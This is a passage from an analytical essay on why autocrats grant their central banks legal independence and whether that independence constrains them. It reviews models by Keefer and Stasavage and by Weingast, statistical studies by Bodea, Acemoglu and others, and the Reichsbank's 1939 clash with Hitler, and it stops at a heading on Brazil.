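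This explanation is weak if rulers give up nothing by passing the law, because a ruler who plans to raid the central bank can then pass it too, and investors should learn nothing from it. But not having such a law may still count against a country once most others have one, so even a cynical ruler has a reason to sign it.

Lenders gave governments another reason to reform their central banks. The IMF began to make some of its loans conditional on such reform, and a government short of foreign currency might well pass a new law to get one. But the evidence that this drove reform in autocracies is mixed. Redwood found no clear link between a central bank's legal independence and whether its country had taken part in an IMF programme in the previous two years. The laws of neighbouring countries predicted independence much better, which could mean that autocrats copy one another or that whole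 regions face the same outside pressure.

The remaining motive for removing a governor is to shift blame. Algeria's president replaced the central bank governor in 2016, when falling oil prices were hurting the economy. But scapegoating a governor can undermine the impression the law was meant to create. Redwood notes that frequent removals make policy look chaotic, and that governments often insist a governor left for personal reasons. Investors will probably stop believing this excuse if a ruler uses it often.

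These motives help explain why autocrats pass such laws, but they are weaker at explaining why some refuse. A ruler who could safely ignore a statute and still get its benefits should always sign it. Yet China and Vietnam have kept their central banks legally dependent, and 28 of the 130 reforms reduced independence. Perhaps dependence is also a signal, to people inside the country. Angola's 2010 constitution, which strengthened President José Eduardo dos Santos, made central banking the exclusive responsibility of the state. Redwood interprets this as a way to show potential challengers that dos Santos controlled everything, including money.

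### Which autocrats grant the most independence?

Redwood suggests instead that some rulers refuse because they worry the law might work. The study covers 1970 to 2012 and scores each autocracy from 0 to 1 on personalism, meaning how far one leader controls the party, senior appointments and the military. Median legal independence was highest in the middle of the scale, at 0.43 and 0.44 in the two middle quarters of cases, compared with 0.35 in the least personalist quarter and 0.39 in the most personalist.

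According to Redwood, rulers at the two ends of the scale have opposite reasons for granting little independence. When a ruler shares power with a strong party, granting the central bank independence by law is risky because colleagues in the party could help the bank turn its legal rights into real ones. A ruler who controls everything avoids that risk but gains little, because investors can see that the law means nothing. For rulers in between, the law is believable enough to be useful and not yet dangerous. President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, for instance, gave the central bank legal independence and encouraged its leaders to train abroad.

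This seems to contradict Bodea and colleagues, who found the highest average in personalist regimes. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies sort countries. Bodea and colleagues put each regime in one category, so their personalist group can include leaders who dominate without controlling everything. If many of these leaders have middling scores on Redwood's personalism scale, they could raise the group's average even though the most extreme rulers grant less. Redwood found no highly personalist autocracy whose reforms had raised its central bank's score above 0.52.

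The samples differ as well. Redwood uses another definition of autocracy, and the average score is 0.41, against 0.45 in Bodea and colleagues' data. Redwood's models also adjust for the year. This matters because personalism and legal independence have both risen over time, which could make personalist regimes appear to favor independence more than they do. But the adjustments cannot be the whole explanation, because the unadjusted medians also peak in the middle.

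The peak is not very high. After adjusting for other influences, Redwood's model predicts a score of 0.38 for the least personalist regimes, 0.43 for those in the middle and 0.39 for the most personalist. For comparison, a single reform letting the central bank's board, rather than the president, appoint the governor would add about 0.037. Communist governments score much lower than other autocracies, which might have explained the low figure for party regimes. The pattern held when Redwood accounted for this, though in a smaller sample of 66 countries.

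If Redwood is right, the second position describes the most personalist regimes well. It is less accurate where a ruler has to share power, because a ruler who refuses to sign for fear of being bound does not believe the third premise.

### Do institutions only reflect the balance of power?

A more recent form of scepticism applies even if the ruler can be punished. In *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, Pepinsky (2013) reviewed three prominent books on ruling parties and similar institutions in autocracies. He argued that such institutions may be by-products of deeper political and economic relations, with no effect of their own.

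Suppose a country's exporters are rich, well organised and hostile to inflation. To keep their support, the ruler holds inflation down and gives the central bank an independent charter. A researcher who compared this country with others would find that independence and low inflation go together. But the exporters caused both, and if they lost their influence, the ruler could revoke the charter and print money.

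On Pepinsky's account, the exporters restrain this ruler, not the charter, whereas Hobbes would say that nothing does. If Pepinsky is right, a neighbouring ruler who copied the charter word for word in a country without powerful exporters would be no more constrained than before. In a companion essay in *Authoritarianism*, Pepinsky (2014) notes that on this approach the same institution will do very different things in different regimes. He does not think this makes the study of institutions worthless, and says that neither approach is the "correct" one.

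The usual reply is that something can have a cause and still have effects, as when people buy locks because they fear burglars and the locks then keep burglars out. In the example, the charter might outlast the exporters' influence by several years, because changing it takes effort and attracts attention. The charter also puts people in office who may develop their own aims. Bodea and colleagues point out that central bankers learn from an international profession that values low inflation and freedom from politics, whatever the ruler intended when appointing them.

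This reply shows only that institutions could have effects. To find out whether they do, a researcher needs differences in the law that did not come from the country's own balance of power. Bodea and colleagues looked for such differences using the average legal independence of neighbouring countries. Governments often follow their neighbours, and the neighbours' average had a correlation of 0.52 with a country's own score. If the neighbours' laws affect a regime only through its own law, the part of its law that follows theirs can serve as a rough experiment.

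When Bodea and colleagues used this method to test whether independence affects the survival of dominant-party regimes, the estimates pointed in the same direction as their simpler ones but were much less precise. The method also works only if the neighbours' laws have no other connection with what happens in the country. They controlled for how democratic the neighbours were, but a regional debt crisis could still push several governments to reform their central banks and bring down one of them for reasons unrelated to the reform.

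## Third position: experts bind only where someone else can punish the ruler

Pepinsky argues that powerful exporters restrain the ruler and that the central bank's charter merely reflects their influence. Under the third position, people like the exporters still hold the power to restrain the ruler, but they often can't use it without experts, because they disagree among themselves about policy and see little of what the ruler does.

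### Keefer and Stasavage's model

A veto player is a person or body that has to agree before a policy can change. An absolute ruler is the only veto player, while a president who needs the consent of a party committee is one of two. In *The Limits of Delegation*, Keefer and Stasavage (2003) argued that the effect of an independent central bank depends on how many veto players there are and how much they disagree.

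In outline, the banker sets the inflation rate after people have agreed their wages. A veto player with the right to make proposals can then suggest another rate, which replaces the banker's only if every other veto player accepts it.

Suppose the ruler is the only veto player and wants 6% inflation, while the banker wants 1%. Whatever rate the banker sets, the ruler replaces it with 6%. Workers and firms expect this, so the central bank changes nothing.

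Now there is also a party committee, which wants 2% inflation. The ruler still makes the proposals, and each side prefers inflation rates closer to its own target. Inflation starts at 4%. Without a central bank it stays there, because the committee blocks any increase and the ruler blocks any cut.

If a central bank takes over, the banker can cut inflation from 4% to 2% and keep it there. The ruler would like to raise it, but the committee wants exactly 2% and rejects every proposal to change it.

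The banker can't hold 1%, because the ruler and the committee would then both want a higher rate. The committee wants 2%, so it would accept anything up to 3%, which is as far from its target as 1% is. The ruler therefore proposes 3% and gets it. A banker who wants 1% does better by setting 2%. If the committee had the right to make proposals, it would propose 2% and the ruler would agree, so the banker would lose nothing by trying for 1%.

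| Rate the committee wants | Lowest rate the banker can hold if the ruler wants 6% |
| --- | --- |
| No committee | 6% |
| 8% | 6% |
| 6% | 6% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 2% |

A committee helps the central banker only if it is stricter than the ruler. Keefer and Stasavage likewise predicted that delegation works better the more the veto players disagree, and found support for this in data on inflation and the replacement of central bank governors.

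Without a central bank, veto players make policy harder to change but don't necessarily keep inflation low. If a crisis had pushed inflation to 8%, the committee would have accepted the ruler's proposal of 6% as an improvement, and inflation would have stayed at 6%.

A ruler who will want 6% inflation once wages are fixed may still agree to such a bank beforehand, because of the time inconsistency described under the first position.

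The model assumes that a veto works. In an autocracy, the ruler could ignore the committee and order the bank to deliver 6% anyway. The committee's refusal then matters only if the committee can punish the ruler for overriding it, so the override cost C depends on what the committee can do.

### Who can punish an autocrat

Insiders remove far more dictators than popular uprisings do. In 1964 the Soviet party leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev, and senior Saudi princes deposed King Saud in favour of his brother. A junta can also constrain a ruler if each commander keeps control of his own troops, and Barros argues that Chile's did. An army outside the government can refuse to put down protests. Foreign creditors can't depose a ruler, but they can stop lending to one who needs the money.

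Many autocracies have a body that looks able to punish the ruler. According to Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), about two-thirds of authoritarian regimes had a ruling party, both during and after the Cold War, and more than three-quarters had a legislature. Most of these bodies are probably not veto players in practice, because a ruler can fill a parliament with people who will never block anything. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* argues that a party makes the ruler's promises believable only if it actually controls who gets political posts and its members expect it to last. If the ruler hands out the posts personally, ambitious members will side with the ruler.

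Even powerful allies may not know when the ruler has cheated them. Suppose a ruler has promised the generals a fifth of the country's oil revenue, and this year's payment is small. The oil price may have fallen, or the ruler may have kept the difference. Generals who guess wrong will either let a theft pass or start a needless rebellion. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils ease this problem, which comes from the secrecy of authoritarian government. But power-sharing lasts only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Council members who have lost their troops may still receive accurate accounts, but they can no longer punish the ruler for cheating.

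In *Investment Without Democracy* (2007), Gehlbach and Keefer modelled how a ruling party protects its members' property. When the ruler seizes something from one member, the other members find out, but people outside the party learn only of their own losses. Resistance is dangerous unless enough victims join in.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why party size matters. In it, only party members invest, resistance is safe when more than 10 people join, and the ruler keeps only a quarter of what they seize if the victims resist. The ruler can rob 10 members quietly and keep everything, or rob everyone and face resistance. In a party of 30, robbing everyone brings in as much as robbing 7.5 members quietly, so the ruler stops at 10. In a party of 60, it brings in as much as robbing 15 quietly, so the ruler robs them all. A party of 10 or fewer could never resist safely.

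The ruler in this example still robs 10 people. Similarly, a ruler who forces through one small loan over experts' objections or dismisses one obscure auditor may anger too few people to be in danger.

Gehlbach and Keefer apply their argument to China. They say changes in the Communist Party after Mao let leaders make believable promises to party members, whose investment then helped drive growth. They also found more investment in autocracies with older ruling parties. This is weaker evidence, because a party's age is only a rough sign of how well organised it is, and peace may both keep a ruling party in power and attract investors.

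Rulers have a good reason to avoid creating groups that can punish them. A general with enough troops to protect the central bank could also use them to seize the presidency. Paine points out that sharing power makes the ruler's allies more dangerous, so it does not always solve the problem of broken promises.

### Why the ruler's colleagues need a clear line

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated policing a ruler as a coordination problem in a game with a ruler and two groups. In a version that the economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui used for experiments, the ruler can take 6 from a group but gains only 3, because half is destroyed. The attempt fails only if both groups resist, which costs each of them 1. The ruler's best tactic is to rob one group and give the other 1 of the 3. If the game is played only once, a self-interested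 group takes the bribe, and the robbed group can't stop the ruler alone.

Over many rounds, the groups can protect each other. Suppose they expect that if either group stands aside, cooperation will end and the ruler will rob both from then on. Standing aside gains the favoured group 2 today (the bribe plus what it saves by not resisting) but loses it 6 in every later round. The group should therefore resist if it values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one.

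But the game has another stable outcome, in which the ruler robs the same group forever and the other always stands aside. Which outcome occurs depends on what the groups expect of each other. To resist together, they also have to agree on what counts as an attack. If the army chief thinks printing money to cover a tenth of the budget is normal and the party treasurer thinks it is theft, a ruler who prints that much will face only one opponent.

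Experiments suggest that communication between groups helps restrain a ruler, but only partly. In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), the player acting as ruler left both groups alone in 7% of rounds when they could not communicate and in 25% to 37% when they could. In a follow-up, *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012), students played many rounds. When the same three students stayed together throughout, rulers attacked in 67% of the later rounds without communication and in fewer than 45% with it.

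Rulers in the follow-up also punished people for helping each other. In one set of games where attacks persisted, the favoured player resisted alone in the first round nine times, and in eight of these the ruler targeted that player next. When the researchers hid the players' identities from the ruler, joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%. Real ministers are probably more reluctant than these students to resist first, because they may be risking prison rather than a few dollars.

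In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) explain how a body with no force of its own can help people coordinate punishment. They imagine a seller with two customers, who can stop the seller from cheating only if both boycott. The customers have different ideas of what cheating is, so neither can rely on the other to join in. A body that publicly classifies each act as a breach or not solves this problem, provided each customer expects the other to follow its rulings.

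Such a body has to be clear, stable and independent. Customers who join a boycott give something up now and benefit only if future rulings protect them, so they must be able to predict those rulings. They also have to agree with the rulings often enough to make taking part worthwhile. But the rulings need to satisfy only the people needed to punish the ruler. By the same logic, a central bank might bind a ruler by protecting the savings of army officers while doing nothing for farmers.

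### What the experts add

Suppose the law forbids the central bank to lend the government more than 5% of last year's tax revenue. The finance minister asks for 8%, and the bank's governor refuses and writes to every member of the ruling council. Each councillor now knows that the government tried to exceed the limit, and that the others have had the same letter. They don't have to understand monetary policy or agree on the best rate of inflation to see this.

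The experts set a limit and signal when the ruler crosses it, and the councillors can punish the ruler for doing so. Lohmann's point that a governor's dismissal is hard to explain away applies here too, though the audience may be a dozen people rather than millions of voters.

If this is right, whether experts constrain a ruler depends heavily on whom they can talk to. A central bank governor who reports only to the president cannot warn anyone else, even with a ten-year term. Egypt's 2003 law shortened the governor's term and made the governor report directly to the president, and the second change may have weakened the bank more than the first.

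### Are the experts superfluous?

One objection is that a party committee that can depose the ruler might not need a central bank to control inflation. China lends this some support. Gehlbach and Keefer argue that its party leaders could make believable promises to members, yet its central bank has remained legally dependent.

Keefer and Stasavage's model suggests a reply. The committee in the example already had a veto, but without a banker it had to accept 4% inflation. Delegation lowered inflation to 2%, because the banker could change policy without the ruler's agreement and the committee then only had to block further changes. The experts also save the committee from watching the accounts itself, which busy generals and party bosses may do badly.

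The reply is weaker when the people who can punish the ruler have their own experts. A foreign lender that sends its own economists to inspect the books every few months has little need for the governor's warnings. Even if the reply is right, the experts still serve whoever protects them. The banker in the example wanted 1% and had to settle for the committee's 2%. If the committee lost its power over the ruler, inflation would return to 6%, however well the banker argued.

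### When the ruler's colleagues want the same thing

A second objection is that the people who could punish the ruler may not want to. If the ruler and the committee both want 6% inflation, the banker can't hold it any lower. Emergencies make this more likely. Suppose a war breaks out, and the ruler wants 10% inflation to pay for it while the committee wants 7%. The lowest inflation the banker can hold jumps from 2% to 7%, although nobody has changed the law or lost any power.

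Having more veto players helps constrain a ruler if their interests differ. If three veto players each had an independent, even chance of siding with the ruler, all three would do so only one time in eight. But a threat to the whole regime gives them all the same reason to side with the ruler, so they may be least useful in a crisis.

This is consistent with the third position, which is only that experts bind a ruler on questions where someone powerful disagrees with the ruler. Foreign creditors may defend a central bank that keeps the currency stable, but they have no financial reason to defend a judge who frees dissidents. An army waiting for its wages may want the government to print money.

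Colleagues who disagree with the ruler may still give way. Bandeira (2024), in *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots*, sets aside the problem of coordination and asks why insiders would oppose a ruler who can bribe or repress them. In his model, one motive is the chance to replace the ruler. Another is that insiders who openly opposed a breach escape the punishment that falls on the ruler's allies, so votes have to be public.

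The voting rule also affects how easily a ruler can get past a council. Suppose a council of nine has to approve any change. If the vote must be unanimous, the ruler would have to bribe all nine members, but could get past a single dissenter by jailing that person. If one vote in favour is enough, the ruler needs to bribe only one member. Under majority rule, the ruler has to bribe five or jail five, and neither is easy. This complicates Keefer and Stasavage's advice, because a lone veto player who protects the central bank is also an easy target.

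Bandeira's example of failure is Sudan. In 2019 the army deposed the dictator Omar al-Bashir and, under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, signed a constitutional charter that shared power with civilian leaders. But the army still commanded the soldiers, and two years later it staged another coup, which left al-Burhan in control.

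## Does legal independence change what autocracies do? The statistical evidence

If the second position is right, central bank laws should make no difference in an autocracy. If the third is right, they should matter only where a party, a junta or someone else can check the ruler. If the first is right, they could matter in any autocracy that badly needs lenders or investors.

Most researchers have looked for an effect of legal independence on inflation, which nearly every country records. But low inflation is ambiguous evidence of constraint, because a ruler who has decided to reduce inflation may sign an independence law and stop printing money in the same year.

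### Inflation and political checks

Keefer and Stasavage tested their veto-player model by combining each country's legal independence score with a measure of its checks and balances. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) summarise the result in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*: legal independence was associated with higher inflation unless the checks were strong enough. In *The limits of delegation*, Keefer and Stasavage also found that governments with several veto players were less likely to replace central bank governors for political reasons. Dismissals are better evidence of constraint than inflation is, because sacking a governor is a way of overriding the bank.

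Checks work partly by exposing what a ruler has done. J. Lawrence Broz argued in *Political System Transparency and Monetary Commitment Regimes* (2002) that democratic politics makes broken rules visible to the public and the opposition. An autocrat who controls the newspapers can pressure a central bank governor with few people finding out. Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks, in *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (2015), also tied the benefits of independence to democratic institutions. By then, most researchers agreed that independence mattered in democracies. According to Bodea and colleagues, they reached this view largely because they found it hard to identify what might check a dictator and had little data on central banks in autocracies.

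Acemoglu and colleagues compared each country with its own past, using 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, because countries with strong checks differ from the rest in many other ways. They expected reform to have little effect where politicians already answered to others, since inflation there was already low, or where politicians answered to nobody, since they could ignore the new law. They therefore expected the largest effect in countries between these extremes.

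The study grouped countries by their average score on a seven-point scale of constraints on the executive. Among the 40 countries that reformed their central banks, reform was associated with a fall in inflation of about 24 percentage points in the middle group, starting from the sample's average of 58%. A few hyperinflations raise that average. Starting from the median rate of 8%, the same estimate implies a fall of 11 points, which is more than the median rate itself. The estimate is therefore a better guide to countries with very high inflation than to typical ones.

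Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect in countries with strong constraints. The results for weak constraints, which matter most here, are less clear. Most estimates showed no effect, but some showed a fall in the long run, and the researchers usually could not rule out an effect as large as the one in the middle group. Only eight countries had weak constraints, including China, Indonesia and Singapore. The study also left out Africa and the former socialist states, where many of the world's autocracies were.

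Zimbabwe, which they discuss separately, fits the second position well. A 1995 law gave its central bank its own budget and made controlling inflation the only aim of monetary policy. President Robert Mugabe later turned to hyperinflation anyway, when he had no other way to pay the army and his main supporters.

Acemoglu and colleagues also found signs of a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one way of buying support use another more. In the middle group, government spending rose by about 1% of GDP soon after reform and by 5% in the long run, although this result was less robust than the one for inflation. Their main example is Colombia, a democracy that made its central bank independent in 1991. Three years later, it emerged that President Ernesto Samper's campaign had taken money from a drug cartel. Samper needed allies to avoid impeachment, and several observers thought he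 bought them with large pay rises for teachers and other public employees. The central bank was tightening monetary policy at the same time.

Samper left the central bank alone, but he could get much of what he wanted without it. Another source of money lowers the gain from overriding the experts (G), so even a weak deterrent may be enough to protect them. An autocrat with oil revenue or a state-owned bank might tolerate an independent central bank for the same reason. Such a ruler accepts the central bank's monetary decisions but remains largely free to spend as they like.

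### Inflation in autocracies

More recent studies link legal independence to lower inflation in a wider range of countries. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found this in developing countries in *More Effective than We Thought* (2020). Olaniran and Ndako (2025), in *Independence of Central Banks in Nondemocratic Regimes*, studied only countries that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, consistently rates as authoritarian. They used 21 years of data for each of 42 countries, 22 Islamic and 20 non-Islamic, and treated these as two groups.

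In both the Islamic countries and the others, more legal independence went with lower inflation in the long run. In the short run, it made no clear difference in the Islamic countries and went with higher inflation in the others. One possible reason is that governments often reform their central banks in the middle of an inflation crisis.

The long-run result is a problem for the second position, because the sample includes Venezuela, Zimbabwe and other countries whose leaders had few effective checks on them. But legal independence was the only explanatory variable in the main model, so the model can't separate the effect of the law from that of, say, a new finance minister who cut the deficit in the same years. Olaniran and Ndako also didn't separate party regimes from personalist ones, as a test of the third position would require. They report that the effect depends on national income,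 but this finding deserves less trust because an identical column of estimates appears in two tables, where it supposedly describes different groups of countries.

IMF staff found a small and slow effect in a region with many autocracies. *Central Bank Independence and Monetary Policy Effectiveness* (Gershenson, Akbal and colleagues, 2026) compared the Middle East, Central Asia and the Caucasus with the rest of the world. It tracked inflation for several years after a country's independence score rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of a typical difference. By the fourth year, inflation was 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower across the groups of countries studied. In the Middle East and Central Asia, there was no statistically significant effect after one year.

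A slow effect is plausible, since officials need time to put a new law into practice. But Gershenson and colleagues found no statistically significant link between independence and inflation in the region when they used a simpler method that did not trace the effect over time. They suggest that wars and other conflicts may have hidden a link. The IMF also has a stake in the answer, because it promotes these laws.

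The Gulf monarchies keep inflation low by fixing their exchange rates rather than through central bank independence. IMF staff think the credibility of a fixed rate can partly replace practical independence. A fixed rate is also easier to monitor than a governor's autonomy, because anyone who changes money can see when the government abandons it.

*The limits of central bank independence for inflation performance*, published in *Public Choice*, reaches the opposite conclusion about independence, using data on up to 147 economies between 1970 and 2012. Inflation can affect legal independence as well as the other way round, so the article relies on differences in independence that go with a country's level of democracy, much as Bodea and colleagues relied on those that followed neighbouring countries' laws. By this method, more independence leads to higher inflation, a result that comes mainly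 from developing countries. The proposed explanation is that central bankers whom nobody can monitor are free to pursue goals other than stable prices.

This reversal depends on the assumption that democracy affects inflation only through the central bank's legal independence. The article's defense is that government policy can cause inflation only through the central bank. But an elected government may put less pressure on the bank than a dictator would, even under the same statute. Democracy would then affect inflation without changing legal independence, and the method would give the wrong answer.

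Studies of inflation therefore disagree even about the direction of the effect. An outcome the ruler clearly did not want would be better evidence of constraint.

### Why an independent central bank might endanger a ruling party

Bodea and colleagues argue that an effective central bank makes dominant-party regimes more likely to collapse, because it cuts off money the ruler needs to buy support.

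A ruling party often stays in power through patronage, or benefits for loyal supporters. It may control who gets subsidised housing, fertiliser, scholarships or land titles. This helps the party win elections by wide margins, which also discourages ambitious insiders from attempting a coup. Patronage is expensive, and in a poor country with few other lenders, the central bank is a tempting source of cash.

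Suppose the law limits central bank lending to the government, and the central bank governor refuses to exceed the limit before an election. A personalist ruler can ignore the refusal, but one who answers to party colleagues may have to accept it. A ruler who accepts it has less to hand out, and the party loses supporters.

The argument requires both colleagues who can check the ruler and a regime that depends on mass patronage, and only party regimes reliably meet both conditions.

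| Type of regime | Can colleagues check the ruler? | Does it depend on mass patronage? | Does independence go with more frequent collapse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dominant-party | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personalist | No | Yes | No |
| Monarchy | Sometimes, through the royal family | Much less | No |
| Military | Sometimes, through a junta | Much less | No |

To test this, Bodea and colleagues used data on 94 autocracies from 1970 to 2012 to estimate the chance that a regime would collapse in a given year. They controlled for income, population, trade, oil and gas production, the regime's age, and how democratic its neighbours were. They also controlled for year and region, so that a wave of collapses such as the one around 1990 would not distort the result. Legal independence made no clear difference when they treated all autocracies alike, but it did when they let its effect differ for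 party regimes.

The model predicts that a party regime with an independence score of 0.1 has a 0.4% chance of collapsing in any one year, compared with 6% at a score of 0.8. Over twenty years, the chance of collapse is about 8% at the lower score and 71% at the higher one.

The size of this increase is uncertain, because the coefficients that Bodea and colleagues publish for the same model imply a smaller, though still large, increase. With all else equal, raising a regime's score from 0.1 to 0.8 would increase a yearly risk of 0.4% to about 2.7%, or 42% over twenty years. In a simpler comparison, party regimes lasted an average of 38 years with below-average independence and 24 years with above-average independence.

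Bodea and colleagues then checked whether independence goes with lower spending, as their explanation requires. They used data on 126 countries, including democracies, and compared each country with its own past. In party regimes, their coefficients imply that raising the score from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers government spending by about 2.4% of GDP in the first year, a noticeable cut given that these regimes spent 26.5% of GDP on average. In military regimes, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

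The estimated cut grows over time, because each year's budget starts from the previous one. In the long run it would reach about 9% of GDP, more than a third of what an average party regime spends. Few countries have changed their laws so drastically, but the effect still seems too large to come from a central bank statute alone. Something else may have been reducing these budgets at the same time.

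The finding also appears to contradict the seesaw effect, in which spending rose after reform, but this may be because the two studies cover different countries. Many of the countries Acemoglu and colleagues studied could raise taxes or borrow elsewhere when the central bank stopped lending, while poor African party regimes usually had fewer alternatives. The IMF staff found no direct effect of independence on government budgets after allowing for other differences between countries, but they did not look at party regimes separately.

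### What a dangerous constraint implies

If Bodea and colleagues are right, their study is the best statistical evidence that experts can constrain an autocrat. A ruler who simply agrees with the central bank might accept lower inflation, but would be unlikely to deprive their own party of money and lose power as a result. Spending fell even though the gain from overriding the bank (G) must have been large in at least some of these cases.

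The third position predicts this pattern, in which the law seems to matter in party regimes but not in personalist ones. The second position, that a ruler facing collapse would simply take the money, would predict the lack of an effect in personalist regimes, but it is harder to reconcile with the apparent effect in party regimes.

It is less clear why the ruler's colleagues would defend the bank. They also lose their jobs, and perhaps their freedom, if the regime falls, so they have good reason to help the ruler raid the central bank before a difficult election. Perhaps they do not see the danger in time. They may also fear the voters less than they distrust a ruler with unlimited cash, who could build a personal following and push them aside. Bodea and colleagues show that party regimes differ from other regimes, but they do not observe party leaders protecting a governor.

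A ruler who understood the risk would try to avoid such a law. This fits Redwood's finding that autocrats who share power with a strong party tend to grant less legal independence than those in the middle of the scale. It also suggests that an effective constraint gives the ruler a strong reason to remove it. Egypt's 2003 central bank law may be an example.

Bodea, Garriga and Higashijima (2020) note in *Central Bank Independence and the Fate of Authoritarian Regimes*, a later summary of their research, that outsiders who promote these laws may get the economic effects they intended but also political effects they did not expect. Only 52% of autocratic breakdowns between 1970 and 2010 led to democracy. In party regimes, central bank independence was associated with a higher risk of both democratic transition and replacement by another autocracy.

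### Other explanations for the result

Autocrats choose their own central bank laws, so whatever led a ruler to sign one may also have brought the regime down. Bodea and colleagues tried to rule this out by using each country's independence score from six years earlier, and they found the same result.

Neither this test nor their less precise one with neighbouring countries' laws deals fully with long economic crises. Suppose a party regime runs out of foreign currency and turns to the IMF, which asks for a new central bank law and deep spending cuts. The party can no longer pay its supporters and loses power eight years later. Independence would then be correlated with lower spending and collapse, as in the data, even if the governor never refused the government anything. Party regimes would also suffer most, because they depend most on patronage. The controls that Bodea and colleagues list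 include income and economic growth but not IMF programmes, so this explanation remains possible.

Indonesia, one of the paper's examples of a party regime with a very independent central bank, gained its high independence score in 1999. The dictator Suharto had resigned the year before, during a financial crisis, so the law behind that score cannot have caused his fall.

Collapses are also rare. Only 43 party regimes broke down between 1970 and 2010, about one a year worldwide, so the estimated difference between party regimes and other autocracies is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to one twice as large as the main estimate. Misclassifying a few regimes could change the estimate considerably.

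The index adds another source of error because it measures the text of the law. According to IMF staff, central banks in emerging and low-income economies are, on average, less independent in practice than in law, while the reverse is true in rich countries. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller, so they can't easily explain the effect found in party regimes. But they make the lack of an effect elsewhere harder to interpret. A personalist ruler's central bank law might have no effect because the ruler ignores it, or it might have a modest effect that researchers can't detect because the score is too poor a guide to practice.

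The most serious difficulty is that some of the party regimes with the highest scores share a central bank. Bodea and colleagues' main examples include Senegal, Ivory Coast and Niger, all members of the Central Bank of West African States. A president of Senegal cannot rewrite the bank's statute or dismiss its governor alone, because the other member governments also have a say. The bank may well constrain a ruler, but that constraint need not come from the ruler's own party.

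This would still support the third position in its broad form, since the other governments are outsiders who can deter interference, but it would not show that a ruling party can protect a purely national central bank. Bodea and colleagues report that their result holds when they leave out any single country or region. Leaving out sub-Saharan Africa would remove every member of the shared bank, so these countries probably don't explain the whole result. A direct test would compare party regimes that control their own central banks with those that share one.

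## When central bankers refused: Germany, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and Russia

Central bankers in Germany, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and Russia all came into open conflict with their rulers or with powerful people around them. Accounts of such conflicts describe what the ruler wanted and what happened to the officials who refused, so they can sometimes show whether a ruler tried to overrule the central bank and gave up, which correlations between laws and outcomes can't show.

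A sample chosen for open conflict overstates how often experts lose, but it is useful for finding out what a ruler loses by winning.

### Germany, 1939

The directors who wrote to Hitler in January 1939 had spent years helping him pay for rearmament. Hitler brought Schacht back as president of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, in 1933, partly because he was well regarded abroad. According to *In Search of the Reichsbank*, a history of the bank, Schacht replied "Any amount, my Führer" when Hitler asked what the bank could contribute to public works and weapons.

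Much of the money came through the Mefo bill, named after a front company for the state. An arms manufacturer delivered its goods and drew a bill on the company. The state guaranteed the bill, so the Reichsbank could buy it and the manufacturer got its cash. The bills fell due after three months, but the government could have them renewed for up to five years. In effect, the government was borrowing from its own central bank and getting around the limits in the banking law. In January 1939, Schacht and the other directors put the total at about 12 billion Reichsmarks. Investors outside the bank held half of this and could demand cash for it at any time.

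Schacht and Hitler had little to quarrel about while unemployment was high, because the new money put idle people to work. That changed after 1936, when the economy reached full employment and more spending mostly raised prices and wages. The directors calculated that the currency in circulation grew from 5.3 to 8.2 billion Reichsmarks between March and December 1938, a larger increase than in the previous five years.

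By then the government was desperate for cash. It had failed to sell the public 415 million Reichsmarks of its latest 1.5 billion loan. According to the Nuremberg judgment, in the text on PHDN, Schacht had also refused the finance minister a special credit to pay civil servants. The alternative to printing money was to slow rearmament, so Hitler's gain from overriding the bank (G) was very large.

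In the memorandum, the Reichsbank's directors asked Hitler to limit spending to what taxes and ordinary borrowing could cover, and to give the finance minister control over all of it. They also asked for effective wage and price controls, and for the Reichsbank alone to decide how the state used the money markets. Every director signed, although two signatures would normally have been enough. Hitler read it on 19 January and flew into a rage. A witness testified that he called it mutiny, according to the trial transcript from Harvard Law School.

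Hitler's response was nevertheless discreet. The dismissal letters to Schacht and two other directors cited a clause of the banking act, and an accompanying decree was marked not for publication. In *Letter to Schacht*, Hitler (1939) thanked Schacht warmly, and he kept him on as a minister. The regime also drew up a new law that let Hitler instruct, appoint and dismiss the directors and ended majority voting on the board. It kept this law secret until June because it worried about public opinion.

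Hitler evidently expected an open break to harm him, but it did him little harm. *German Finances*, a news report in Papers Past, described consternation among bankers and industrialists, none of whom could remove Hitler. The witness at Nuremberg said the finance minister had been on the directors' side, but the minister too could keep his job only as long as Hitler wanted him.

Hitler also thought he could control prices without the bank. As Notes on the Crises recounts, he had told Schacht that the currency stayed stable because anyone who asked for higher prices was arrested. Price controls hid the inflation for years, while goods became scarcer and worse. As Deutschlandmuseum's *The D-Mark is here!* describes, the Reichsmark eventually lost almost all its value, and the western occupation zones replaced it in June 1948. By then Hitler had been dead for three years. The consequences of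 inflation can't restrain a ruler who can postpone them by force for as long as he expects to need the money.

The directors may not have been trying to stop Hitler. Ernst Hülse, one of the three Hitler dismissed, later recalled Schacht saying after the Munich Agreement of September 1938 that they had to force their own departure. Schacht told the court much the same. If they were right, the memorandum was closer to a resignation letter, and its failure is weaker evidence that experts could not have influenced Hitler. But Schacht was on trial for helping to prepare the war and had a strong reason to describe it this way. In the memorandum, the directors objected to rearmament only on financial grounds and wrote that they had "gladly cooperated" until then.

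### Brazil, 1967

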